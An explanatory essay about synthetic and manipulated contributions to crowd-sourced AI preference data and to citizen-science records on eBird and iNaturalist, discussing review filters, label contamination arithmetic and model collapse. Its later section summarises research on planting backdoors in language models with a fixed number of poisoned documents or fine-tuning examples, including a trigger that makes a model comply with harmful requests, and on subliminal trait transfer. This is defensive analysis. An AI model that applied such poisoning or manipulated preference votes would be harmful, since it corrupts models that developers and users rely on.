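# Keeping synthetic and manipulated contributions out of crowd-sourced AI training and feedback data

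## What crowds contribute to AI training and how synthetic content gets in

AI developers depend on large numbers of outside people for data to train and test their models. These people write sample texts, label pictures, or choose the better of two chatbot answers. Citizen science, in which volunteers collect or classify research data, has worked with strangers in much the same way for far longer. Its volunteers photograph birds and insects, name the species, and upload the records to a shared database. In both cases, the people who use the data mostly have to trust that a camera took the photograph and that whoever submitted a judgement made it themselves.

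That trust has become harder to justify now that image generators and chatbots are cheap and good. Synthetic content is text, images, sound or labels that an AI model produced wholly or largely, and some of it is now mixed in with people's work. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) found in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowds had seen AI-written answers in their data. About 1,400 images on iNaturalist, a platform where people post sightings of plants and animals, are flagged for AI use, according to The Next Web's *A rare bird appeared in Brazil. AI had put it there*. Neither figure measures the true rate, because both count only what somebody noticed, and the first counts researchers rather than answers.

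Synthetic content is a problem when it contaminates a dataset, meaning that it doesn't match the dataset's description. An example is a model's label in a column of human labels. Synthetic content isn't harmful in itself, and many developers use AI-made labels openly and allow for their faults.

### From one vote to a chatbot's behaviour

In a single comparison, a contractor might read a question about the dose of a medicine and two answers written by a language model, then mark the first answer as better. Fortune (2023) reported that Google contractors who rated answers for the company's Bard chatbot had to assess subjects from medication doses to state laws without specific expertise.

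The contractor's choice becomes one row of preference data, a record of which of two or more AI answers a person judged better. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) writes such a row as $(X, Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}, Z)$, where $X$ is the prompt, the two $Y$s are the answers and $Z$ is the label, 1 if the first answer won and 0 if it lost. When an AI model does the judging, the label becomes $\widehat{Z}$. But the data file contains a 1 or a 0 either way, so a researcher can treat human and AI labels differently only if someone kept them separate from the start.

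*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes four steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the dominant method of this type. First, people rank the outputs of a language model. If several people ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority. The developer then uses the results to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

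The third step is where a vote turns into something more general. In the usual set-up the reward model assigns scores $r_1$ and $r_2$ to the two answers, and the probability that a person prefers the first is

$$P(\text{first preferred}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training shifts the scores so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible, which means that the contractor's vote pushes $r_1$ up a little and $r_2$ down a little. But the reward model has no separate entry for each answer. It computes every score from the same set of internal parameters, so the push spreads to answers that resemble the winner. If the first answer won because it sounded confident, confident answers to questions that no contractor ever saw will tend to gain as well. By the fourth step the people have left the process, and the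 reward model alone scores the new answers. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, drop the reward model and train the chatbot on the comparisons directly. The label still shapes the result, just by a shorter road.)

One bad vote among many thousands does very little. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, deliberately corrupted labels in tests with models of 86 million to 2 billion parameters. Between a sixth and a third of the labels had to be wrong before the reward signal halved. The standard accuracy measure for reward models stayed virtually unchanged throughout, so a developer who watched only that measure would not have noticed the damage.

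### From one photograph to an archive and a classifier

A wildlife photograph takes a similar route, but more people look at it along the way. On iNaturalist, the photographer uploads the picture with a date and a place, and other users suggest or confirm a species name. Some are highly skilled, such as Kris Anderson, an independent mantis specialist who has made more than 26,000 identifications there, according to Ryan's *The Creatures Born From Code*. Records that pass can go on to the Global Biodiversity Information Facility, an international database that ecologists use to study where species live. iNaturalist does not share flagged records, according to Australian Photography's *Researchers warn AI could be undermining wildlife photography*.

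Observers submit checklists of the species they see to eBird, the Cornell Lab of Ornithology's bird-recording platform, and reviewers and curators oversee the quality of submissions. Photographs and sound recordings from the checklists go into the Macaulay Library, which eBird describes as scientific evidence and which hundreds of scientific papers have used. The archive also supplies training data for Merlin Photo ID and Merlin Sound ID, which identify birds from pictures and recordings. According to eBird's policy, the accuracy of the submitted media directly affects the accuracy of these tools.

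The photograph has two uses, and a false photograph does damage in both. Ecologists use it as evidence that a species was in a certain place on a certain day, and a single invented sighting can suggest that a species has shifted its range. Developers use it, paired with the species name, as an example to train the classifier. Here the photograph corresponds to the pair of chatbot answers, the species name to the vote, and the classifier to the reward model.

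The parallel is limited, though, because many preference labels can't be checked the way a bird sighting can. This matters for nearly everything that citizen science might teach AI developers. A specialist with a decent photograph can usually settle whether a bird was an oriole, and some preference labels can be settled too, as when one of the two doses is wrong. But as Coyne points out, if the task is simply to say which output one prefers, there may be no independent fact for the annotator to give evidence about. Honest votes are also not especially steady. When Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, left out the most inconsistent annotators in two RLHF datasets, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. An odd-looking vote is therefore weak evidence of a fake, whereas a report of a red-winged blackbird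 in central Brazil is quite good evidence that something has gone wrong.

### Volunteers, paid workers and ordinary users

Volunteers contribute because they like the subject and, fairly often, because they like to find rare things. The Irish Examiner's *AI-altered images on birdwatching forums are putting research at risk* calls a species outside its normal range the "holy grail" for many birdwatchers. Alexander Lees, an ecologist at Manchester Metropolitan University, says in the same article that wildlife photographers can be obsessed with getting a beautiful picture. Both motives can make records less accurate. But a volunteer builds up a visible history of records with dates, places and photographs, and other volunteers, some of them experts, review those records publicly.

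Paid workers contribute for the money. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes a man in Brighton who was about to begin a doctorate in literature, needed extra income, and answered an advertisement from Outlier, a company that hires people to train language models. Xu and Malkin (2026) observe in *A Penny for Your Prompts* that when pay is the only reward, some people will be content to finish as fast as possible, whatever their answers contain. The platform typically keeps an account for each worker and an approval rate, the share of the worker's past jobs that customers accepted, and leaves customers to check the work.

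An approval rate is a poor guide to whether a contributor uses AI. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin paid people $1.25 each for a five-minute survey on two platforms, admitting only those with approval rates above 98%. They suspected AI use in 8% of the responses from Prolific and 83.7% of those from Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and the researchers inferred AI use from signs such as pasted text but could not confirm it. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain such a large gap between groups that met the same approval threshold.

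Ordinary users contribute by pressing a thumbs-up button in a chatbot, or by voting on a public website that shows answers from two unnamed models side by side. Most of them want an answer or are curious, and the rating is a by-product. The operator may be able to link a vote to an account, or only to a browser session and a network address. It can look for patterns across many votes, but nobody examines individual votes the way the mantis specialist examines a single record. Voting also takes almost no effort and is open to people with a stake in the result.

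### Four routes in

A contribution consists of an item (a photograph, a text, a pair of answers), a label that somebody attached to it (a species name, a vote), and a contributor, the person the account is supposed to represent. Any of the three can be false independently of the others, and different routes of contamination affect different parts.

| Route | Item | Label | Contributor |
|---|---|---|---|
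| Content generated outright | False | Usually false as well | Usually genuine |
| Real content altered by an AI tool | Partly false | Sometimes false | Genuine |
| Delegated judgement | Genuine | Not the contributor's own, though perhaps correct | Genuine |
| Deliberate manipulation of votes or ratings | Genuine | Misstates what the voter thinks | Often false |

Some contributions are generated entirely by AI. In *Synthetic Species in Practice*, Anderson (2026) describes a picture of a dead leaf mantis that an iNaturalist user submitted, supposedly from a tropical forest in Malaysia. The head, antennae and body patterns did not fit any species Anderson knew, and he concluded that an image generator had made the animal. It was the second such mantis he had documented. The first had anatomy that no insect could have, but he writes that the newer one was far more plausible and might get past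 anyone but a specialist. Workers can do the same with text by pasting in a chatbot's essay. In both cases the item itself is fake, so a reviewer who studies it closely has at least a chance of detecting it.

**Real content altered by an AI tool.** Lees and his colleagues gave Google's Gemini 3 a genuine photograph of an epaulet oriole, a South American bird, and asked it to "make this look better". It produced an almost perfect red-winged blackbird, a North American species from a different genus. Ryan reports that an iNaturalist user had done much the same in good faith, creating an apparent first record of the blackbird in Brazil, which the platform later hid. Some press accounts say the user's mistake involved the same bird and prompt as the researchers' demonstration, so they may have confused the two. Lees thinks such edits are much more common than wholly invented animals, and Tony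 Iwane of iNaturalist thinks most cases on the platform are unlikely to be malicious.

A manipulated photograph can still have a correct label. eBird shows a photograph of a Grasshopper Sparrow before and after an AI "enhancement". The tool removed the food from the bird's bill, drew a false lower bill in its place, and added a dark stripe at the side of the throat that many sparrows have but Grasshopper Sparrows do not. The species, place and date are still correct, so an ecologist mapping the species can still use the record, but a classifier trained on the photograph would receive the correct name with the wrong markings. eBird warns that curators could find such an edit very hard to detect, which makes it a good example of a fluent fake, a synthetic or manipulated contribution with no visible flaw to reveal it.

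**Delegated judgement.** A contributor takes a label or vote from an AI model and submits it as their own. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, asked people to choose between pairs of AI-written research plans, and in a pilot they caught an annotator using a language model to choose. Inspecting the plans could not have revealed this, because they were AI-written by design, as the items in preference data nearly always are. A detector of AI writing would have flagged every plan, whether or not the annotator had used a model to choose.

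How much a vote delegated to an AI differs from a real one depends on the model. When Goel and colleagues compared AI judges with the majority of three human experts on 100 samples, GPT-5-Thinking picked the same plan about 75% of the time and Claude-4-Sonnet 50%, which is no better than chance. These models date from 2025, and experts also disagree with one another. A worker who copied GPT-5-Thinking's choices would look like a reasonably competent annotator, but about a quarter of the labels would differ from the experts' majority choice.

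**Deliberate manipulation of votes or ratings.** Supporters of a company might learn to recognise its chatbot's style on a public comparison site and vote for it every time. The answers are genuine and real people cast the votes, but the votes do not reliably record which answer the voter found better. If one supporter votes through fifty accounts, forty-nine of the contributors are false too.

False contributors also turn up in paid work, where the aim may only be to get hired. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI-training jobs, including one post with a screenshot of an Outlier dashboard. Someone who buys such an account might still do the work carefully and produce good labels. The false identity would hardly matter for a question about a medicine, but it matters a great deal if the developer chose annotators to represent a particular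 population. Votes then count because of who cast them, which Coyne calls the authority model.

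## Deciding what to exclude and how much contamination matters

Keeping synthetic content out of a dataset first requires a rule about what counts as synthetic. A ban on all AI use works badly because many phones enhance photographs automatically, and an annotator who checks a drug dose with a chatbot may well produce a better label than one who guesses. The wildlife platforms have had to work out a more precise rule.

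### What the wildlife platforms allow

eBird and the Macaulay Library require media to "faithfully represent the organism, sound, or environment as it appeared" at the time. iNaturalist, in a help page from October 2025, asks for images and sounds that accurately reflect the organism and the scene. Their detailed lists mostly agree, with a few differences.

| Edit | eBird and Macaulay Library | iNaturalist |
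|---|---|---|
| Cropping, natural adjustments to exposure and colour | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI noise reduction in photos | Only at very low levels that invent no detail | Allowed |
| AI upscaling, which enlarges a photo by guessing at missing detail | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Generative fill, which paints invented content into part of a picture | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Replacing the sky or background | Not allowed | Not allowed |
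| Cleaning up sound recordings | Light filters only, no noise reduction | Sound isolation filters allowed |

The rules for sound are strict because, as eBird warns, noise reduction can alter or erase the features that identify a call. The Macaulay recordings are used to train a classifier, and a recording with noise reduction may be a poor training example even if a person can still recognise the call.

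Both platforms judge a picture by whether it is faithful to the animal, and the choice of software is secondary. In one of eBird's examples, somebody pushed the shadows in a Bald Eagle photograph to an extreme setting, which changed the apparent colour of the feathers. The photograph breaks eBird's rule, but a ban on AI tools alone would have allowed it because no AI was involved. In another example, somebody ran a low-resolution photograph of a Large Ground-Finch through an AI upscaler, which made it larger and smoother but gave the feathers the texture of a painting. eBird accepts the original and rejects the upscaled version.

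But both platforms also ban particular tools by name, and these rules are slightly inconsistent. eBird's quick guide tells contributors not to alter media with AI tools, while its longer list permits very light AI noise reduction. The blanket ban has a practical justification, because contributors can apply a fidelity test only if they can see what the software changed, and eBird describes AI enhancement as a black box. Many noise-reduction tools add false detail even at their default settings. Banning a tool is a rough substitute for checking its output, and it makes most sense where the contributor can't check.

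The rule is harder to apply when the camera does the editing. iNaturalist generally tolerates automatic phone processing unless it has clearly made the evidence inaccurate. In the iNaturalist forum discussion *AI edited vs AI generated images*, a member who identifies anoles (small lizards) describes blurry photographs with stripes that no local species should have. The photographs all came from recent Samsung Galaxy phones. The member suspects that the phones' software is adding the stripes, but has no proof, and assumes that the photographers are unaware of it.

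This member usually keeps the observation and identifies the animal only as precisely as the evidence allows, often to the genus or just as "lizards". That seems right because the photograph is good evidence that a lizard was there but bad evidence of its species. It would also be a bad training example for a classifier that learns from skin patterns, which the member worries about too. Whether a photograph is faithful enough therefore depends on what claim it is used to support.

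Another member of the forum proposed a clearer rule, that software may remove information from a photograph but may not invent any. This would permit a lizard cut out against a white background. But someone else pointed out that the background often shows the size of an insect or the plant it was sitting on. Removing the background would discard the part of the picture most useful to an ecologist who studies which insects live on which plants.

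### An equivalent rule for preference labels

iNaturalist also has a rule for labels, which is closer to what AI developers need. In a 2024 copy of its guidelines, it bars machine-generated identifications that no human has overseen one by one. A person may use a machine's suggestion, in other words, but has to look at the animal and take a view.

As a sensible minimum, a developer could copy this directly and require a person to consider each pair of answers. But an identification is meant to be faithful to an organism, and it's often unclear what a preference label is meant to be faithful to. Coyne distinguishes three possibilities, which he calls extension, evidence and authority. This distinction settles most of what a policy on AI assistance has to decide, though he does not set out to write one.

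Under the extension model, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every answer themselves. Coyne's main example is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI project whose researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. They tended to turn away candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. On this view, a label is correct if the designers would have given it. If an annotator copies a chatbot's choice and the designers would have made the same one, the label is fine, although the developer has paid a person for a label it could have got more cheaply. The designers can measure the damage by labelling a sample themselves, and they can overrule any label they dislike.

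Under the evidence model, annotators tell the designers something the designers don't already know. It may be a plain fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct. An annotator who looks up the dose, with a search engine or a chatbot whose sources they check, gives better evidence than one who relies on memory. Copying a chatbot's answer without checking it is a problem because the designers will count the label as an independent opinion. Ten annotators who copy the same chatbot have supplied roughly one opinion, along with its errors.

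The evidence may also concern what a community thinks, for instance whether people find it offensive when a chatbot repeats the swear words in a popular song. The developer then wants to know how opinion is divided, and Coyne recommends recording the percentage on each side instead of a single yes or no. Annotators who delegate their answers to a chatbot distort these percentages even if the chatbot is an excellent judge of public opinion. Suppose 60% of people find the lyrics offensive, and the chatbot always correctly reports the majority view. If a quarter of annotators copy it, the recorded figure rises to 70%. The developer could reasonably ask a model to predict public opinion, but it should record the answer as a prediction and not count it as the opinions of a quarter of the public.

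Under the authority model, annotators decide. Coyne compares them to a small legislature, whose decisions have authority because its members are selected randomly or to represent the population. He would use this model for political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should take a stance on who won the 2020 US election. An annotator's vote has no authority if a chatbot chose it, however wise the chatbot is, just as a ballot is invalid if somebody else filled it in. Annotators could presumably still use AI to translate the question or explain an unfamiliar term, as voters use newspapers. But explaining can be hard to distinguish from steering, so a cautious developer would give every annotator the same explanation.

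AI can openly do much of the work while people still make the decision. Coyne describes Collective Constitutional AI, in which a representative group of people chooses written principles and a language model applies them to individual answers. The group keeps its authority because its members know that choosing the principles is their job.

This suggests that a developer should write the rule for each question rather than for the whole project. Coyne notes that even "helpfulness" breaks down into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. An annotator who is asked only "Which answer is more helpful?" can't tell whether consulting a chatbot would be diligence or cheating. If the developer splits the question, the instructions become fairly easy to write. For example, they could say that annotators may use any source to check a dose but must decide for themselves which tone they prefer.

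### The case for letting annotators use AI

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) provides the best evidence against a strict ban. The team assembled 40 million preference pairs from public sources, kept 26 million after curation, and trained a family of reward models that outperformed much larger ones. Annotators could use search engines and leading language models. For factual questions they had to use a search engine, and for code they had a language model run the program and check the result. The paper still calls this human annotation. The protocol prohibited full reliance on language models, and annotators remained responsible for the final choice.

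They then took pairs that people had already labelled under this protocol, relabelled them in four different ways, and measured how often the new labels matched the old ones.

| Method | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, plus similar human-labelled examples | 93% | 84% |

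The guided combination beat unaided people by 12 points on objective questions and 8 on subjective ones. A developer who banned AI tools based on the first row would lose accuracy.

The comparison somewhat favors the combination, because the people who made the reference labels also had AI tools. Someone working without tools would probably disagree with those labels more often, even where the tools had caused the original annotator to make a mistake. The annotators also prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they couldn't decide, so the remaining pairs were the easiest to agree on.

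A second experiment avoids the circularity because Liu and colleagues scored the resulting reward models on outside benchmarks. The starting model averaged 71.0. Adding data from annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised this to 71.4. With guidance on what to look for in each pair, the score reached 72.1, and with the full protocol, including tools, it reached 74.2. In a separate test, curation by language models alone added 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation added 2.3. So annotators do better with tools, which did very little on their own. The language models dated from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would likely close some of the gap, especially in mathematics and coding.

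The results fit Coyne's scheme quite well. Human curation with language models beat unaided people by 6 points on objective questions but by only 1 on subjective ones. The subjective gain was larger when the models also saw similar pairs that people had labelled, which teaches them the annotators' standard. This is a success for the extension model, but a developer can learn little from it about what the wider public prefers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their structured protocol may miss minority preferences.

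A crowd platform would also struggle to reproduce these conditions. Liu and colleagues employed in-house annotators and later did some of the annotation themselves, so they had a fair idea of whether people followed the protocol. A rule that permits AI as a tool but forbids copying its answer is very hard to enforce with anonymous workers on a platform.

### How many delegated labels a majority can survive

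No check catches everything, so the developer also has to decide how much contamination it can live with. Simple arithmetic gives a first answer.

Suppose that 55% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and that a popular chatbot prefers A only 20% of the time. Let $c$ be the share of labels that annotators copied from the chatbot. The recorded support for A is then

$$0.55(1-c) + 0.20c = 0.55 - 0.35c.$$

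This reaches 50% when $c = 0.05/0.35 = 1/7$. If more than one label in seven comes from the chatbot, the data will show a majority for B, although most people prefer A.

A worker who clicks without reading picks A half the time, so random labels pull the result towards a tie. The recorded support for A becomes $0.55 - 0.05c$, which stays above 50% until every label is random. A contributor who looks diligent but pastes in a chatbot's choice can do more harm than an obviously lazy one, because copying pulls the result towards the chatbot's preference, which may be B.

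More generally, if a share $p$ of people prefer A and the chatbot prefers it at a lower rate $q$, with $p$ above one half and $q$ below it, the majority reverses once the delegated share passes

$$c^* = \frac{p - 0.5}{p - q}.$$

| People who prefer A | Chatbot's rate for A | Delegated share that reverses the majority |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | Above 1 in 7 |
| 55% | 0% | Above 1 in 11 |
| 55% | 45% | Above 1 in 2 |
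| 52% | 20% | Above 1 in 16 |
| 80% | 20% | Above 1 in 2 |
| 55% | 60% | Never |

The second row may be the most realistic for a single pair of answers, because a chatbot that sees the same pair repeatedly will often make the same choice. It also describes organised voters who all back B. In the last row, the chatbot sides with the majority, so delegation exaggerates the majority instead of reversing it, as with the song lyrics.

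Delegated labels do damage well before they reverse the majority vote. In the reward-model formula from the previous section, a 55% preference for A corresponds to a lead of about 0.20 points. If one label in ten comes from the chatbot, recorded support drops to 51.5% and the lead to 0.06. The reward model has then lost 70% of the signal, although the majority vote still looks correct. The same number of random labels would leave a lead of 0.18. A developer who wants to know the percentage itself to within one point can tolerate only about 1 delegated label in 35.

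These figures apply to large numbers of votes. With few votes, chance matters more than contamination. If 55% of people prefer A and 45% prefer B, a majority of five honest voters will still favour B about 41% of the time. Random labels make this worse, even though they never reverse the underlying preference. When half the labels are random, A's margin over 50% shrinks from 5 points to 2.5, and the developer needs roughly four times as many votes to detect it.

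The share of delegated labels on each question also matters more than the average for the dataset. Annotators are probably more tempted to ask a chatbot when the answers are long or technical. A dataset with 5% delegated labels overall might have 20% on its hardest questions, enough to reverse the majority in the example. Wu found that it takes many wrong labels to halve the reward signal, which is reassuring about a reward model as a whole. But close or difficult questions are still vulnerable, and those are often the ones for which a developer wanted human opinions.

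### Training on a model's own output

When people contribute texts or images instead of votes, there is no majority to count, and contamination does a different kind of harm. The best-known example is model collapse, which *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) describes as a progressive loss of performance and diversity in models that train repeatedly on their own output. That paper traces the idea to a 2024 paper by Shumailov and colleagues.

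When models train on other models' output, rare things tend to disappear first. If an image generator has correctly learned that one mantis in a thousand is bright pink, and it produces 1,000 mantis pictures to train the next model, there is a 37% chance that none of them shows a pink one. The next model would then have no pink mantises to learn from, and no later generation could recover them from synthetic pictures alone. Unusual phrasings and minority opinions disappear in the same way.

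The harm from contamination depends on how much of the training data is synthetic. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) treats collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a more alarming theoretical result, "strong" model collapse, in which as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. But a model that has stopped improving is still usable, and proofs of this type apply to simplified models.

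The usual reply is that developers keep their real data and can avoid collapse by adding to it. *Preventing Model Collapse Under Overparametrization* (2025) studies linear regression, a far simpler method than a neural language model, and shows that mixing in fresh real data at every round keeps the error bounded over any number of rounds. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) presents an analysis in which merely accumulating data prevents collapse but cannot improve the model from one round to the next.

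Careful selection may help when a training pool contains synthetic data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) reports an experiment in which researchers trained an image generator on 32,768 real images and used it to produce 10,000 synthetic ones. They pooled both sets with 10,000 fresh real images, so about a fifth of the pool was synthetic. A new model trained on 40,000 images selected from the pool by an entropy-based method outperformed the original. It also did far better than a model trained on 40,000 images picked at random from the same pool. Some of the gain over the original may have come from the fresh real images, but both new models drew on the same pool, so the selection must have mattered too.

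A few AI-written essays in a crowdsourced dataset will not make a model collapse, and the reply about real data seems basically right. But it depends on the developer knowing which data are real. Crowds are one of the main sources of fresh human material, and if some of that material came from a chatbot, the remedy fails without the developer noticing.

### When a handful of items is enough

The contamination discussed so far matters as a proportion of the data, but deliberate attacks can work differently. Souly, Rando and colleagues demonstrated this in October 2025 in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tried to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. In their main experiment, the model was supposed to produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

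The researchers trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Including repeat runs and variations in the amount of clean text, they trained 72 models. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models read more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

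Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later stage in which developers teach a trained model how to behave, often with examples from outside contractors. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, examples that taught it to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

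This differs from the one-in-seven calculation, where extra honest votes dilute the bad ones, probably because those honest votes concern the same question as the bad ones. Clean documents don't contain the trigger phrase, so adding more of them gives the model no evidence about how to respond to it. Similarly, one false blackbird record is harmless in North America, where there are thousands of genuine ones, but not in Brazil, where there are none.

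A developer therefore needs two limits. For careless or delegated contributions, a percentage limit on each question is enough. For attacks, the limit has to be an absolute number. One busy account could submit 250 texts, and a target of 99.9% clean data would allow a thousand bad texts in a collection of a million.

The findings of Souly and colleagues have limits that make them less alarming. The backdoors they studied were simple. They followed up one, which made the model switch from English to German, and found that further training on clean data slowly weakened it. They did not test preference votes, or whether backdoors from early training survive the safety training that commercial models go through. Other researchers have planted backdoors through preference data, but according to Souly and colleagues, none had examined whether the outcome depends on the number or the percentage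 of bad labels.

Training text may also pass on a trait that no reviewer could find by reading it, an effect called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the effect, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats, and then have it continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They delete every response that contains anything except numbers and separators. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists and sometimes begins to name cats as its favourite animal.

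Nief and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models and found the effect fragile. It appeared with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original model unchanged, but disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the wording of the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes a conversation. With one size of add-on, a student model that had acquired a preference for wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of responses with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. Before training, the rate was 8.9%. These results don't fully settle the matter for commercial models, since the original study also found the effect in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

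*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) notes in discussing the original study that the student and teacher must also start from the same underlying model. That makes accidental transmission through crowd work unlikely in most cases. A worker who pastes text from one company's chatbot into another company's dataset probably passes on only the text's visible style and errors. The exception would be a worker who used the same model that the developer was about to fine-tune, which is quite possible if the developer's chatbot is popular.

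The problem that subliminal learning points to is wider, even if subliminal learning itself turns out to be a curiosity. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. Clarke and colleagues found in November 2026 that data with little effect in isolation can do harm as part of a mixture. A limit on the number of bad items depends on someone being able to recognise a bad item by examining it, which is sometimes impossible. In those cases the developer has to train a model on the whole mixture and test how the model behaves.

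## Screening submissions and contributors on arrival

No platform has enough people to examine every submission. eBird passed 2 billion bird observations in June 2025, and birders contributed more than 15.7 million photographs to the Macaulay Library that year, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). Platforms therefore run inexpensive automatic checks on each submission, and people closely examine only the ones that are flagged.

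### eBird's limits by place, date and count

eBird's main check is a table of numbers. For each region, volunteers who know the local birds set the highest count they would expect of each species at each time of year. eBird gives Lubbock County in Texas as an example. A birder can report ten Chihuahuan Ravens there without comment, but eBird flags a report of eleven. The limit for Horned Larks in June is 50. The limit for Barn Swallows drops to zero in winter, and for Common Ravens it is zero all year, so eBird flags even a single one.

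The observer then has to supply details, and the record stays out of public view until a volunteer reviewer accepts it. Reviewers require stronger evidence for rarer sightings. A common bird out of season needs less support than the first record of a species in a region, which sometimes requires a clear photograph or recording.

Volunteers keep adjusting the limits. According to the Vermont Center for Ecostudies in *How eBird Vermont Checks Your Observations*, they may tighten the limit for the Red-headed Woodpecker during events that attract beginners, because many beginners mistake the more common Red-bellied Woodpecker for it. When a limit changes, eBird rechecks all earlier records from the region, so an observer may hear about a sighting years later. Limits for large areas also flag some sightings by mistake. Dark-eyed Juncos breed high in Virginia's Blue Ridge Mountains but are rare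 in the valleys below, and the Virginia Department of Wildlife Resources suggests in *Data Guys* that filtering by elevation would remove many of these mistaken flags.

About 6% of eBird submissions fall outside the limits, according to a Cornell figure cited in an audit of eBird. Reviewers had examined a slightly lower share by 2018, almost 23 million of about 500 million observations, according to Kelling's *Improving Data Quality in eBird* (2018). Kelling also counted more than 190,000 hours of review work, or about 30 seconds per record. eBird had about 1,300 reviewers at the time. By 2024 it had over 2,000, according to Burgin's *eBird Reviewer Spotlight*.

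If 6% of records are still flagged, eBird's reviewers face about 12 million flagged records a year, an average of 16 a day each, but the actual load is very uneven. Marie Hosch, who reviews records for part of Florida, told 10,000 Birds in *An Interview with Marie Hosch, an eBird Reviewer* that she often handles five or more a day in winter and only a handful a week in summer. Some regions have only one or two reviewers.

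Reviewing this small share of records can still catch a large share of honest mistakes. Suppose that one checklist in 100,000 contains a false report of any given species. If a common bird is correctly reported on one checklist in five, only about one report of it in 20,000 is false. If a stray from another continent is correctly reported on one checklist in a million, ten reports out of eleven are false. Half a minute of review is therefore far more likely to catch a false report when spent on the stray. Kelling's figures are consistent with this, since reviewers validated only 57% of the records they evaluated. But the arithmetic assumes that false reports are equally likely for rare and common species, and a person who wants to get a false report into eBird can pick a common bird.

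iNaturalist has a similar check that relies on a statistical model instead of local experts. Its geomodel predicts where each of more than 90,000 species occurs, and iNaturalist's *Using the Geomodel to Highlight Unusual Observations* (2024) describes how volunteers can sort records by how unusual their locations are. For the Joro Spider, an Asian species that is spreading across the southeastern United States, the most unusual record came from Oklahoma and the next two from Boston. The Boston spiders had made headlines, so an odd location can also mean a discovery. Most of the records that the tool first brought up were errors, though. One user who looked at the 20 most unusual observations in Alaska thought that 18 were probably mistakes.

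The geomodel also makes mistakes. It still marked Italian Cave Salamanders in Germany as unexpected, despite more than 60 observations of a well-documented introduced population. The bigger difference from eBird is that iNaturalist leaves an unusual record visible while it waits on a list for volunteers to check, whereas eBird hides a flagged record until a reviewer accepts it.

### False records that fit the limits

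Streby and three anonymous colleagues tested what happens when people submit invented sightings to eBird (*Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, 2026). In 2017, they created accounts for 196 imaginary birdwatchers and submitted 1,188 fabricated checklists. Most of the checklists contained only species that eBird classed as expected for that place and date. Near the end, they also used each account to report one bird slightly outside its expected range or season.

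| Invented records | Submitted and analysed | Accepted by eBird |
|---|---|---|
| Within eBird's limits | 19,295 | 19,295 (100%) |
| Just outside eBird's limits | 93 | 27 (29%) |

Streby and colleagues conclude that eBird's process forces data to conform to eBird's existing beliefs rather than validating it. The preprint is polemical and describes a seven-year dispute with Cornell over the experiment. In a comment on *Assessing veracity of web-based citizen science projects*, Alexander Lin-Moore objects that the reviewers kept out most of the fakes the filter flagged, so the system worked as advertised. He calls the conclusions "overreaching in the extreme".

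Lin-Moore is right about the flagged records. Streby and colleagues treat the 29% as the rate at which eBird accepts true sightings just outside its limits, but their records were false and supported with stock phrases from a prepared list, whereas genuine observers can often offer a photograph or a proper description. The 93 records are also fewer than half of the out-of-range records the team submitted, because it excluded 102 to comply with restrictions on the study. Some of the unaccepted fakes had been left in the queue, which kept them out of the database but would have kept out a true record too.

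The 19,295 are harder to explain away. The filter tests only whether a sighting is plausible, so it can't distinguish a real sighting from a plausible invention. This may not matter much for a range map, since one more false report of a robin doesn't change the map in a county full of robins. It matters more when bird populations change. Streby and colleagues point out that if a species disappears from a county and nobody lowers the limit, eBird will go on accepting mistaken reports of it, and the decline will be harder to see.

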